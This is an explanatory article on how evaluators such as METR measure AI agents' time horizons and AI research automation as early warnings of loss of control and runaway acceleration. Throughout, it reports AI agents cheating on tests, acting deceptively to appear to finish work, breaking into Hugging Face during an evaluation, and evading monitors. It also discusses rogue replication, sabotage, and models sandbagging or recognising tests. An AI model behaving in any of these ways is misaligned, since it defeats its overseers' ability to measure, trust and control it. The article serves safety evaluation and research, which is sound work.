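# Measuring how well AI agents work alone and automate AI research, as indicators of risk

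## What is being measured, and why it is treated as a warning sign

Evaluations of AI autonomy test how much work an AI system can do without a person's help. Related measurements track how much AI systems contribute to building new ones. Nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies collect both kinds of data, mostly on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The results include the longest task a model can finish, the share of a company's code that AI writes, and how fast new models improve. Evaluators treat these figures mainly as early signs of two dangers, people losing control of AI systems and AI advancing faster than anyone can manage.

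### Agents and autonomy

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. The scaffold first sends the model a goal (in one early test, setting up a Bitcoin wallet) and a list of available actions. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until it finishes the task or the budget runs out.

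In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, allowed its agents a large budget of something like 8 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. One of its researchers gave that figure in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. In many of METR's scaffolds, the model proposes several actions and reviews them before choosing one. A test score therefore depends on both the model and its scaffold, and a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model.

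An AI agent's degree of autonomy depends on how long it runs between human checks and how much direction a person has to give it. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how its own engineers' use of AI changed. At first they copied short snippets out of a chatbot. Later, agents wrote and edited whole files, and by 2026 agents were running code themselves and handing hours of work to other agents. Anthropic compares the levels of autonomy to stages of a career: a junior employee fixes a broken export button, a more experienced one finds out why the network slows under heavy load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next. In 2026 the company reported that Claude could work out its own method for a loosely described problem, but that large gaps remained in choosing which goals to pursue.

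Most tests sit at the lower end of that scale. They use well-specified tasks, which are self-contained and have a clear criterion for success that software can check automatically. Evaluators prefer these tasks because they are easy to score, and much of the later argument about what the scores mean comes from this choice.

### Who does the research, and how fast it goes

In these measurements, AI research means all the research and engineering that produces new AI models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Research automation is the share of this work done by AI agents instead of people. It can range from using a model to suggest hypotheses to having teams of agents do all four activities.

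Acceleration differs from the share of work automated. The acceleration factor is the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier reference period. In the simplest case, agents do a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The same research then takes (1 − *s*) of the time it used to take, so the pace rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The pace doubles when half the work is automated. It rises fivefold when 80% is automated, limited by the 20% that people still do. A large acceleration can therefore happen before full automation, and METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing that possibility.

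Real laboratories depart from the formula in both directions. Experiments need computing power, so if researchers already spend their days waiting for results, agents could take over nearly all the human work without changing the pace much. Human review can also slow research. Progress can accelerate without any automation if a company buys more chips. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy accounts for this by setting a threshold that requires both a doubling of the pace and a plausible case that AI's automation of research, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, explains it.

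A third quantity, the task speed-up, is how much faster a person finishes a task with AI than without it. People often quote it as if it were the acceleration factor. These measures can differ widely, as they do at Anthropic. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. In the second quarter of that year the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, since coding is only part of the job. METR studied the company in October 2026 and found development going about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). These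 figures are compatible because they measure different things over different periods.

### The two dangers

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot reliably stop or correct them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) emphasizes the second condition, that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) classifies scenarios by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). An agent that deletes a database before an engineer switches it off would score low on persistence, while copies of a model running on servers nobody can locate would score high. METR worries most about the extreme case, in which humanity loses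 control of systems that are broadly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with humanity's.

Runaway acceleration is the danger that AI progress becomes too fast for companies, governments and the public to follow. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. In its complete form, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that this point had not arrived and was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Rein described such rapid acceleration as the threat that METR was most concerned about in 2025. He said its possible results include a single organisation gathering great power, and safety tests failing because the AI system understands how it is tested and can game the tests.

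### Why evaluators want an early signal

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the outcome people care about. Economists watch orders for machinery, for example, because they tend to rise before factory output does. Counting catastrophes is a poor way to gauge the two AI dangers, because the count stays at zero until the first one happens. METR wants early warnings because events could unfold too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious.

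Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method from intelligence agencies, which have long faced this problem. The analyst first writes down indicators, the behaviours that would signal the threat, and then looks for indications, documented cases of those behaviours. Their list has seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any of the behaviours, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures no longer work. In August 2026 their institute, the Institute for Security and Technology, placed three recent incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2, which covers isolated cases outside the laboratory (*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026).

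Scores on ability tests should rise before incidents occur. An agent has to be able to carry out a long plan before it can do harm through one, and companies can hand research to agents only after agents have become good at it. This is why Chan and colleagues class ability tests as leading indicators of research automation and track actual use separately, through staff surveys and records of how researchers spend their time. In March 2025, METR advised the US government that long-horizon autonomy and automated AI research were among the capabilities that would amplify risks from AI.

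An early signal of risk can rise even when no harm follows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an example. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning capability threshold. (A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.) These two judgments are compatible, because an early-warning threshold gives no warning if companies cross it only when the risk is already high. A rising score therefore cannot establish how large the danger is. Similarly, Chan and colleagues note that test results can show that research automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is.

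### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish between a model's capability, or what it can do, and its propensity, or what it tends to do. A model that could copy itself to another computer may never do so in ordinary use, and a model prone to evading its instructions may not be capable enough to succeed.

Capability tests mostly underestimate ability, because a model may fail for lack of a suitable tool or prompt. A weak result is little evidence of low ability without elicitation, which is the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test. Overestimates come from reward hacking, which is getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Reward hacking is itself a tendency, so a single cheating run can invalidate the measurement of ability and still be useful evidence about propensity.

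Propensity is harder to measure. Frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, as Chan and colleagues note, so test results may understate the problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that when a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught it to game them.

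A system that cannot do serious harm is safe whatever its tendencies, but this argument covers fewer systems as models become more capable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore divides the risk from agents inside AI companies into three parts: what they could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the attempt would succeed against the company's safeguards. METR applied these questions to a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but METR uses it only to mean that the agents lack this knowledge and permission.

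### From self-replication to long tasks

The first well-known tests of this kind date from 2023, when ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examined agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team tested for what it called autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning an agent's ability to acquire money and computing power, copy itself and cope with new circumstances. It ran each model in a simple loop like the one described above, while a human overseer watched each step and could intervene. The agents managed only the easiest tasks. ARC's early GPT-4 tests used a model without any extra training for the tasks, and ARC warned that such training could change the result.

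According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave its parent organisation, and it took the name METR on 4 December. Between those dates, it argued publicly for responsible scaling policies, under which a company ties its safeguards to the measured abilities of its models. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

Self-replication is an awkward measure because it is one specific feat. For a long time AI systems simply can't do it, which reveals little about how fast they are approaching it. METR began to look for a more graded measure. In December 2023 it offered a bounty for varied, difficult agent tasks, and in May 2024 it started hiring for a project on AI research. One product was RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems that take human engineers roughly eight hours to do decently well.

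Ordinary benchmarks also cover only a narrow band of difficulty. Within a few years each one saturates, meaning that the best models nearly always pass and the test no longer tells them apart. METR wanted one scale that would work for models from 2019 into the future, and it chose the time that tasks take people. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. It is not how long the agent itself runs. The method depends on human baselines, which are the measured or estimated times of skilled people on the same tasks. METR researcher Ben West drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, and METR published the work in March 2025. The main result was the doubling time, which is how long it takes for the best available model's time horizon to double.

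By late 2025 METR had merged its work on autonomy and on research automation into one programme. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives the programme's aim as developing better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. In 2026 METR moved from testing single models to assessing whole companies, with access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

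METR is no longer the only group making these measurements. The AI Security Institute, which the UK government funds, built its own test suite for self-replication. TakeoverBench's *RepliBench*, a web page that tracks scores on the suite, lists 86 tasks in 20 families, from passing identity checks to launching successor agents. Epoch AI, a research group, follows long-run trends, and its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of recent acceleration on three of four measures. AI developers also make measurements. They have data that outsiders cannot collect, and they decide how much of it the public sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as a way to keep useful information from other developers.

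### The kinds of evidence

These groups draw on eight kinds of evidence.

- Task tests show which lengths and kinds of work an agent can finish alone, under test conditions.
- Comparisons with human experts show whether agents match skilled people at particular pieces of AI research.
- Randomized trials, in which chance decides who uses AI on which task, show how much of a task speed-up the AI actually causes.
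- Surveys show how much people believe AI speeds them up, which can be well off the measured effect.
- Records from inside AI companies show how much work developers already hand to agents, and how often people step in.
- Trend data, often in the form of a capability index (a single score that combines many benchmarks, so that evaluators can compare models over time), show whether progress has sped up, though they leave the cause open.
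- Incidents show what agents have done without permission in real systems, in the cases that somebody noticed and disclosed.
- Published risk verdicts show how a developer or an outside evaluator weighs the other evidence, and how much of the judgement rests on material the public cannot check.

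## The argument from long-task ability to loss of control

Most of what an agent can do with a long time horizon is useful work, so a long horizon is not dangerous in itself. Evaluators link it to loss of control by considering what an agent would have to accomplish before people could no longer stop it.

1. An agent can cause a catastrophe by itself only if it completes many steps, such as getting resources, keeping them, recovering from setbacks and avoiding shutdown.
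2. An agent that fails at long tasks cannot complete that many steps.
3. The longer the task an agent does, the harder it is for people to check its work.
4. The best agents can finish longer and longer tasks.
5. So the weakness of agents, which has been a reason to feel safe, is disappearing while human checks become harder.

Someone can accept all of this and still think loss of control is unlikely, because agents may have no tendency to cause harm and people may stop the ones that do. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, but premise 1 is partly a judgement about how a catastrophe would unfold. Nobody can test that by experiment, so the premise rests on scenarios.

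### How well the premises hold up

The growth in task length is the best-supported part of the argument. METR's David Rein said on AXRP in 2025 that an exponential curve fits the data since 2019 very well. He explained that METR measures length and not difficulty because models can solve olympiad mathematics problems that few people can solve, yet struggle with errands not much harder than booking a flight. METR therefore tries to take expertise out of the measure by timing people who already have it, so that the time reflects something like the number of actions a task requires. Rein called that idea hard to define, but it connects a time horizon to the steps in a harmful plan.

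Agents' failure at long tasks is reassuring because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting through each stage of a ten-stage plan, and the stages are independent. Its chance of finishing is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about one in a thousand. However, if a thousand copies each tried separately, the chance that at least one finished would be about 62%. Low reliability therefore protects people mainly when a failed attempt hinders further ones, for instance because somebody notices it and shuts the agents down. Real agents also recover from some of their mistakes, so multiplying the stage probabilities underestimates their chance of finishing.

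Whether longer work is harder to check depends on the reviewer, but it seems to be harder for humans. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too sophisticated for experts to follow. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as code output rose, and far fewer still per line of code from automated accounts.

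The evidence on automated monitors is mixed. In METR's 2025 experiments, monitors that could read a model's written reasoning were better at catching secret work when that work took more text. Longer harmful plans might therefore be easier to spot, but only as long as models reason in readable language. METR also found that models with longer time horizons were better at both monitoring and evading monitors, so it is unclear whether monitoring or evasion will gain the advantage as models improve.

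### Scenarios

Researchers distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer oversee it in any meaningful way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists abilities that active scenarios would require, but notes that experts disagree about which combination of them is needed, and at what level.

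The best-known active scenario is rogue replication, in which an agent copies itself and pays for its own computing. It would need to obtain computers, install and run copies of the model, earn money, and keep all of this going while others tried to shut it down. A task-length test covers the software part fairly well. One of METR's examples of a task that would take an expert more than 20 hours is setting up a system that keeps a language model running through hardware failures, which a self-copying agent would also have to do. The test largely leaves out earning an income, getting past identity and fraud checks, and surviving police efforts to stop the agent. Separate tests of self-replication exist, but Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, found only two studies suitable for their review, and the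 results of these pointed in opposite directions.

A rogue deployment inside an AI company would need less, because the agents there already have computers, access to internal systems and legitimate work to hide behind. They would not have to earn money or leave the company's systems. They would still need engineering skill, which task-length tests measure, as well as stealth, strategic judgement and a sense of how security staff would react. In early 2026, METR found agents significantly weaker at the last three. METR therefore judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it highly robust.

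Sabotage is the clearest exception to the claim that serious harm requires many steps. METR pointed out in 2025 that agents could damage work at AI developers, or at other institutions that depend on them, without replicating or automating any research. Undetected sabotage could weaken later defences against an AI takeover. It might take only a few steps, such as altering the results of one safety experiment, so a short time horizon is little reassurance that an agent couldn't do it. METR left sabotage out of that assessment because it had found it hard to decide which kinds to cover.

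Passive loss of control can happen without a hostile agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AI systems gradually gaining economic, cultural and governmental influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this process, in which wide use of broadly capable AI pushes people out of paid work until they cannot afford what they need and lose their autonomy. This pathway depends on AI systems being broadly competent, inexpensive and reliable enough for organisations to trust, and does not involve deception or self-replication.

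Task-length tests measure some of that competence, mostly in software, but they don't measure how quickly organisations hand decisions over to AI. Passive loss of control doesn't require long tasks either, because the harm can build up from millions of short ones, each of which somebody approved. The long-task argument therefore mainly concerns active loss of control. The review by Uuk and colleagues leaves out passive scenarios altogether.

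### The inability argument

Developers already use the weakness of agents as a formal reason to release them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest type, an inability argument that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.

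A model's tendencies matter little in that case, because the risk from scheming is the probability that the model schemes multiplied by the probability of an unacceptable outcome if it does. Scheming roughly means secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) uses capability tests to estimate the second probability. If it is one in 100,000, the total risk cannot exceed one in 100,000, even for a model that is certain to scheme. As it rises towards one, the total risk approaches the probability that the model schemes.

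To build an inability argument, evaluators list the ways a system could cause the harm, then design proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that any system capable of causing the harm should be able to do. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an agent that supports itself and multiplies on the internet until it has amassed a fortune. One proxy task for this is using a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The evaluators train the model further on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability to cause the harm.

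This conclusion could be wrong if the evaluators missed a strategy, somebody later builds a better scaffold, or the model underperformed on purpose. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a wide margin between what the model can do and what the harm requires. GPT-2, a 2019 model that mostly completed text, has a very wide margin.

METR's 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a time horizon can provide that margin. The model's 50% time horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR projected growth over the next six months, allowed for OpenAI having had a similar model internally for 60 days before release, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results. The result was a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a conservative ceiling.

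METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for rogue replication or for a tenfold speed-up of AI research. An agent with that horizon would fail more than half the time at tasks longer than 20 hours. Its time horizon at an 80% success rate would be around four times shorter, so it would often fail at a day's work. Agents also did worse outside tests. Earlier agents that could solve many one-hour coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and hiding from fraud investigators would require far more reliability.

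By June 2026 the margin had become hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same standard scaffold. Counting the cheating as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, which is below the 20-hour ceiling, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

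Better tests would not fully solve this problem, because useful abilities and dangerous ones overlap. Clymer and colleagues rate capability tests as strong evidence for today's systems but weak evidence for very powerful ones. They expect that AI able to automate half of all cognitive work could probably also support itself and replicate on the internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that once a system crosses such a threshold, its developer has to argue instead that the system will not use the ability to cause unacceptable harm.

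Clymer and colleagues describe three replacement arguments. A control argument relies on the safeguards around the system, a trustworthiness argument on the system's good behaviour, and a deference argument on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust. Control arguments can still use capability tests, because evaluators can measure whether a system gets past its safeguards. Trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems probably require fundamental research advances. As scores rise, safety therefore depends less on things evaluators know how to measure.

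### Ability without inclination

In both *SysAdmin* (2026) and METR's three-part division of risk, loss of control requires a propensity as well as an ability. Evidence for the propensity is weak. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. The rating is not a probability estimate. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, but it was unclear whether models were pursuing goals or matching patterns in artificial prompts.

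There is better evidence that agents will break rules to finish a job. METR found in 2025 that models cheating on its tests were aware that users did not want this, and in 2026 that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or acted deceptively to complete the work or appear to have completed it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR did not know of any agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power. The theoretical case for power-seeking is that money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so an agent strongly directed at a goal will tend to acquire them. Uuk and colleagues say their review does not disconfirm this, since power-seeking may appear only in systems more capable than any tested so far.

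METR gives a practical reason for measuring ability first. It thinks lack of capability did more than alignment to limit catastrophic loss-of-control risk from the models of mid-2026, though it expects alignment to matter more as capabilities improve. This reason is sound while ability is clearly low, but weaker when the main measure of ability ranges from 11 hours to over 270.

METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Good behaviour therefore cannot replace limited ability as evidence of safety, at least until evaluators can distinguish a well-behaved model from one that is careful to avoid detection.

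### Surviving against defenders

A software task doesn't change while the agent works on it, but an agent trying to survive on the internet would face people trying to find it and shut it down, and its early successes could make them try harder. METR accepts this difference and treats benchmark scores as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents rarely perform as well in practice as in tests. For a weak model, the gap between tests and practice therefore strengthens the inability argument.

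A high score is much harder to interpret. By early 2026 agents could finish some software projects that would take people weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. An upper bound that high no longer rules out much, so it matters how far real ability falls below it. Rein acknowledged on AXRP that testing mainly software can overstate general ability. He defended the choice partly because some of the dangers that concern METR depend on software, cybersecurity and AI research skills. He also thought that if AI companies' training methods are general, they may extend fairly easily to other kinds of work.

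Realistic tests against opponents would help, but they are hard to run safely. None of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed had high external validity, so it is unclear whether their results carry over to real use. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to reach high external validity for the most dangerous abilities. If so, some of the uncertainty may be permanent, regardless of what the agents can do.

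### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they dispute that loss of control follows. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power.

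Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI because control does not require a person to approve every action. Organisations can audit and monitor systems, install automatic cut-offs, make actions reversible and give each system only the access its job needs. They also expect people to trust AI only gradually, as it proves reliable. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, people would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it an important decision. Carelessness also hurts companies, as when the self-driving firm Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to inspect the system's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be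 zero.

On this view, a longer time horizon matters much less than what people permit agents to do. *AI is not normal technology* replies that AI can have gradual effects and still be unlike earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will affect jobs slowly but disagrees with them about risk, because AI develops abilities that its makers did not foresee. He thinks this can justify extraordinary government restrictions. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) answered that such restrictions have significant downsides and would erode quickly, since AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They prefer resilience, which means spreading defences across society.

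In their answer to Thompson, which was mostly about misuse by people, they note that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same would be true of an agent that had escaped its operators. Slow adoption therefore protects well against a gradual handover of decisions but poorly against rogue replication.

The idea that systems earn trust in stages was also tested in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, one of the stages meant to catch bad behaviour before it can do damage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they present as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

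The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about how fast organisations hand over consequential work to AI, because people can observe it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks and named the adoption rate as a key metric to track. They expected that organisations would always be tempted to give AI whole tasks, but that the resulting loss of oversight would act as a natural check. Bodkin and colleagues found that review was thinning in open-source AI projects, which is evidence against that check, at least in software. Software may be a special case, because its output is unusually easy to test automatically and the people adopting AI there are often the people building it.

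## The argument from automated research to faster AI progress

Runaway acceleration could happen even if every agent did exactly what its operators wanted. A company would only need agents good enough at AI research to help it build better agents faster. The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, an extremely fast form of recursive self-improvement. Whether he was right depends on how much each gain in ability contributes to the next one.

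### The feedback loop

When AI systems take over research tasks, they add to the labour available for research. This extra labour leads to better training methods, better data and more efficient code. The next systems are then more capable, need less compute to run, or both, so the same chips supply more research labour than before, and the cycle repeats.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software. Companies can put an improved model to work on AI research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Technologies often help to improve their successors, as when better chips run better chip-design tools. AI is different because it could eventually do more of that work itself.

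The same authors estimated that OpenAI's computers could run an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that frontier companies employ. They divided the 10 trillion or so tokens those computers can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that agents produced on RE-Bench tasks in runs of up to eight hours. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

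Even a workforce of that size would not guarantee an explosion, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has taken more and more researchers. In a March 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether AI software progress would speed up on a fixed stock of chips once AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Historical estimates, including theirs, imply that software progress would slow if research labour stayed constant, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Eth and Davidson still thought an explosion plausible, because automation would keep adding labour.

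### The returns parameter

The balance between growing labour and harder problems depends on the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI ability a company gets from a given amount of computing.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays the same, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. The table shows what happens after cumulative research effort doubles once.

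| *r* | Software efficiency and AI workforce | Time until effort doubles again | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as large | 1.4 times as long | Fades |
| 1 | Twice as large | The same | Continues at a steady rate |
| 2 | Four times as large | Half as long | Speeds up by itself |

Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. When *r* is 2, four times as many workers do it, so they finish in half the time. When *r* is 0.5, the workforce less than doubles, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

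The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. If *A* is software efficiency and *E* is research effort, the growth rate of *A* is *E*^λ / *A*^β. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder each advance makes the next one. Under full automation, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1.

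Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals were 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. The data for computer vision and reinforcement learning are therefore compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown.

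Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated how fast progress would accelerate under the central estimates. The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency would then multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling would take 76% as long. The first would take 4.5 months at the recent pace. After nine doublings, about 17 months in all, progress would be more than ten times faster than today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips or data. The acceleration also can't continue forever, because physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1.

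The inputs to these estimates are questionable. Counting papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that language models now depend on. Computing grew quickly over the same years, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from more chips, which would make the estimates of *r* too high. Omitting improvements made after a model's main training would make them too low. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers instead of papers, their figures implied an *r* of about 0.95.

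They also question the equation itself. Economists developed it for economies where research effort grows by a few percent a year, and it predicts almost instant, unlimited progress if the number of researchers grows without limit. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### From a faster task to a faster project

The calculation above assumes that AI does all the research. Until it does, the remaining work limits the speedup, and any time AI takes on its share reduces the speedup further. Suppose that 60% of research work becomes ten times faster and the other 40% takes as long as before. A 100-day project then takes 46 days, with 40 for the unchanged part and 6 for the rest. The whole project is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster.

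If AI does 60% of the work in a 100-day project ten times faster, the project takes 46 days. Making the AI even faster would then help little, because the unchanged work takes up 40 of those days, or 87%. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times faster than without AI. Increasing the share of work that AI can do would help much more. If AI did 90% of the work ten times faster, the project would take 19 days, a gain of about 5.3 times. This is one reason why the large speed-ups people report on individual tasks don't fully translate into faster AI progress.

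The example also assumes that researchers need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. In practice they can do more of the work that has become faster, for instance by analysing each experiment more thoroughly. The Cobb–Douglas formula, which economists often use for inputs that can partly replace each other, gives a gain of 10^0.6, or about four times. The true gain depends on how well the fast work can replace the slow work.

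*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the feedback loop from automated research to faster AI progress needs gains in both efficiency and capability. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, while more capable AI can do a wider range of tasks. Efficiency gains alone eventually stall because the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of chips is divided among more tasks, leaving less computing power for each. A test of capability such as the time horizon measures only one of the two kinds of gain.

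### Experiments need chips

Computing may be the most important slow input. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips no matter how good the idea is. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, adding AI labour without adding chips then affects only the remaining third, so the effective value of *r* is a third of the original estimate. An *r* of 1.9, for example, becomes about 0.6. All of their central estimates fall below 1, which means the acceleration would die out.

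How much automated research would speed up AI progress depends on how far research labour can replace computing. If it can replace a lot, a large AI workforce could design smaller and better-chosen experiments. Otherwise the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and chips changed as the relative price changed. One version of their model suggests that labour can replace computing fairly easily. The other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, suggests that labour can hardly replace computing at all. The data are not enough to show which version is right.

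*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the economists' argument, assuming a particular degree to which research labor can substitute for compute. Under that assumption, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. This limit rules out endless acceleration but is hardly reassuring, since a year's worth of progress would take about 12 days.

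Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs. But one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that some advances help only with more chips. This history may understate how much progress is possible without more chips, because companies with a growing supply had little reason to look for algorithms that work well without one.

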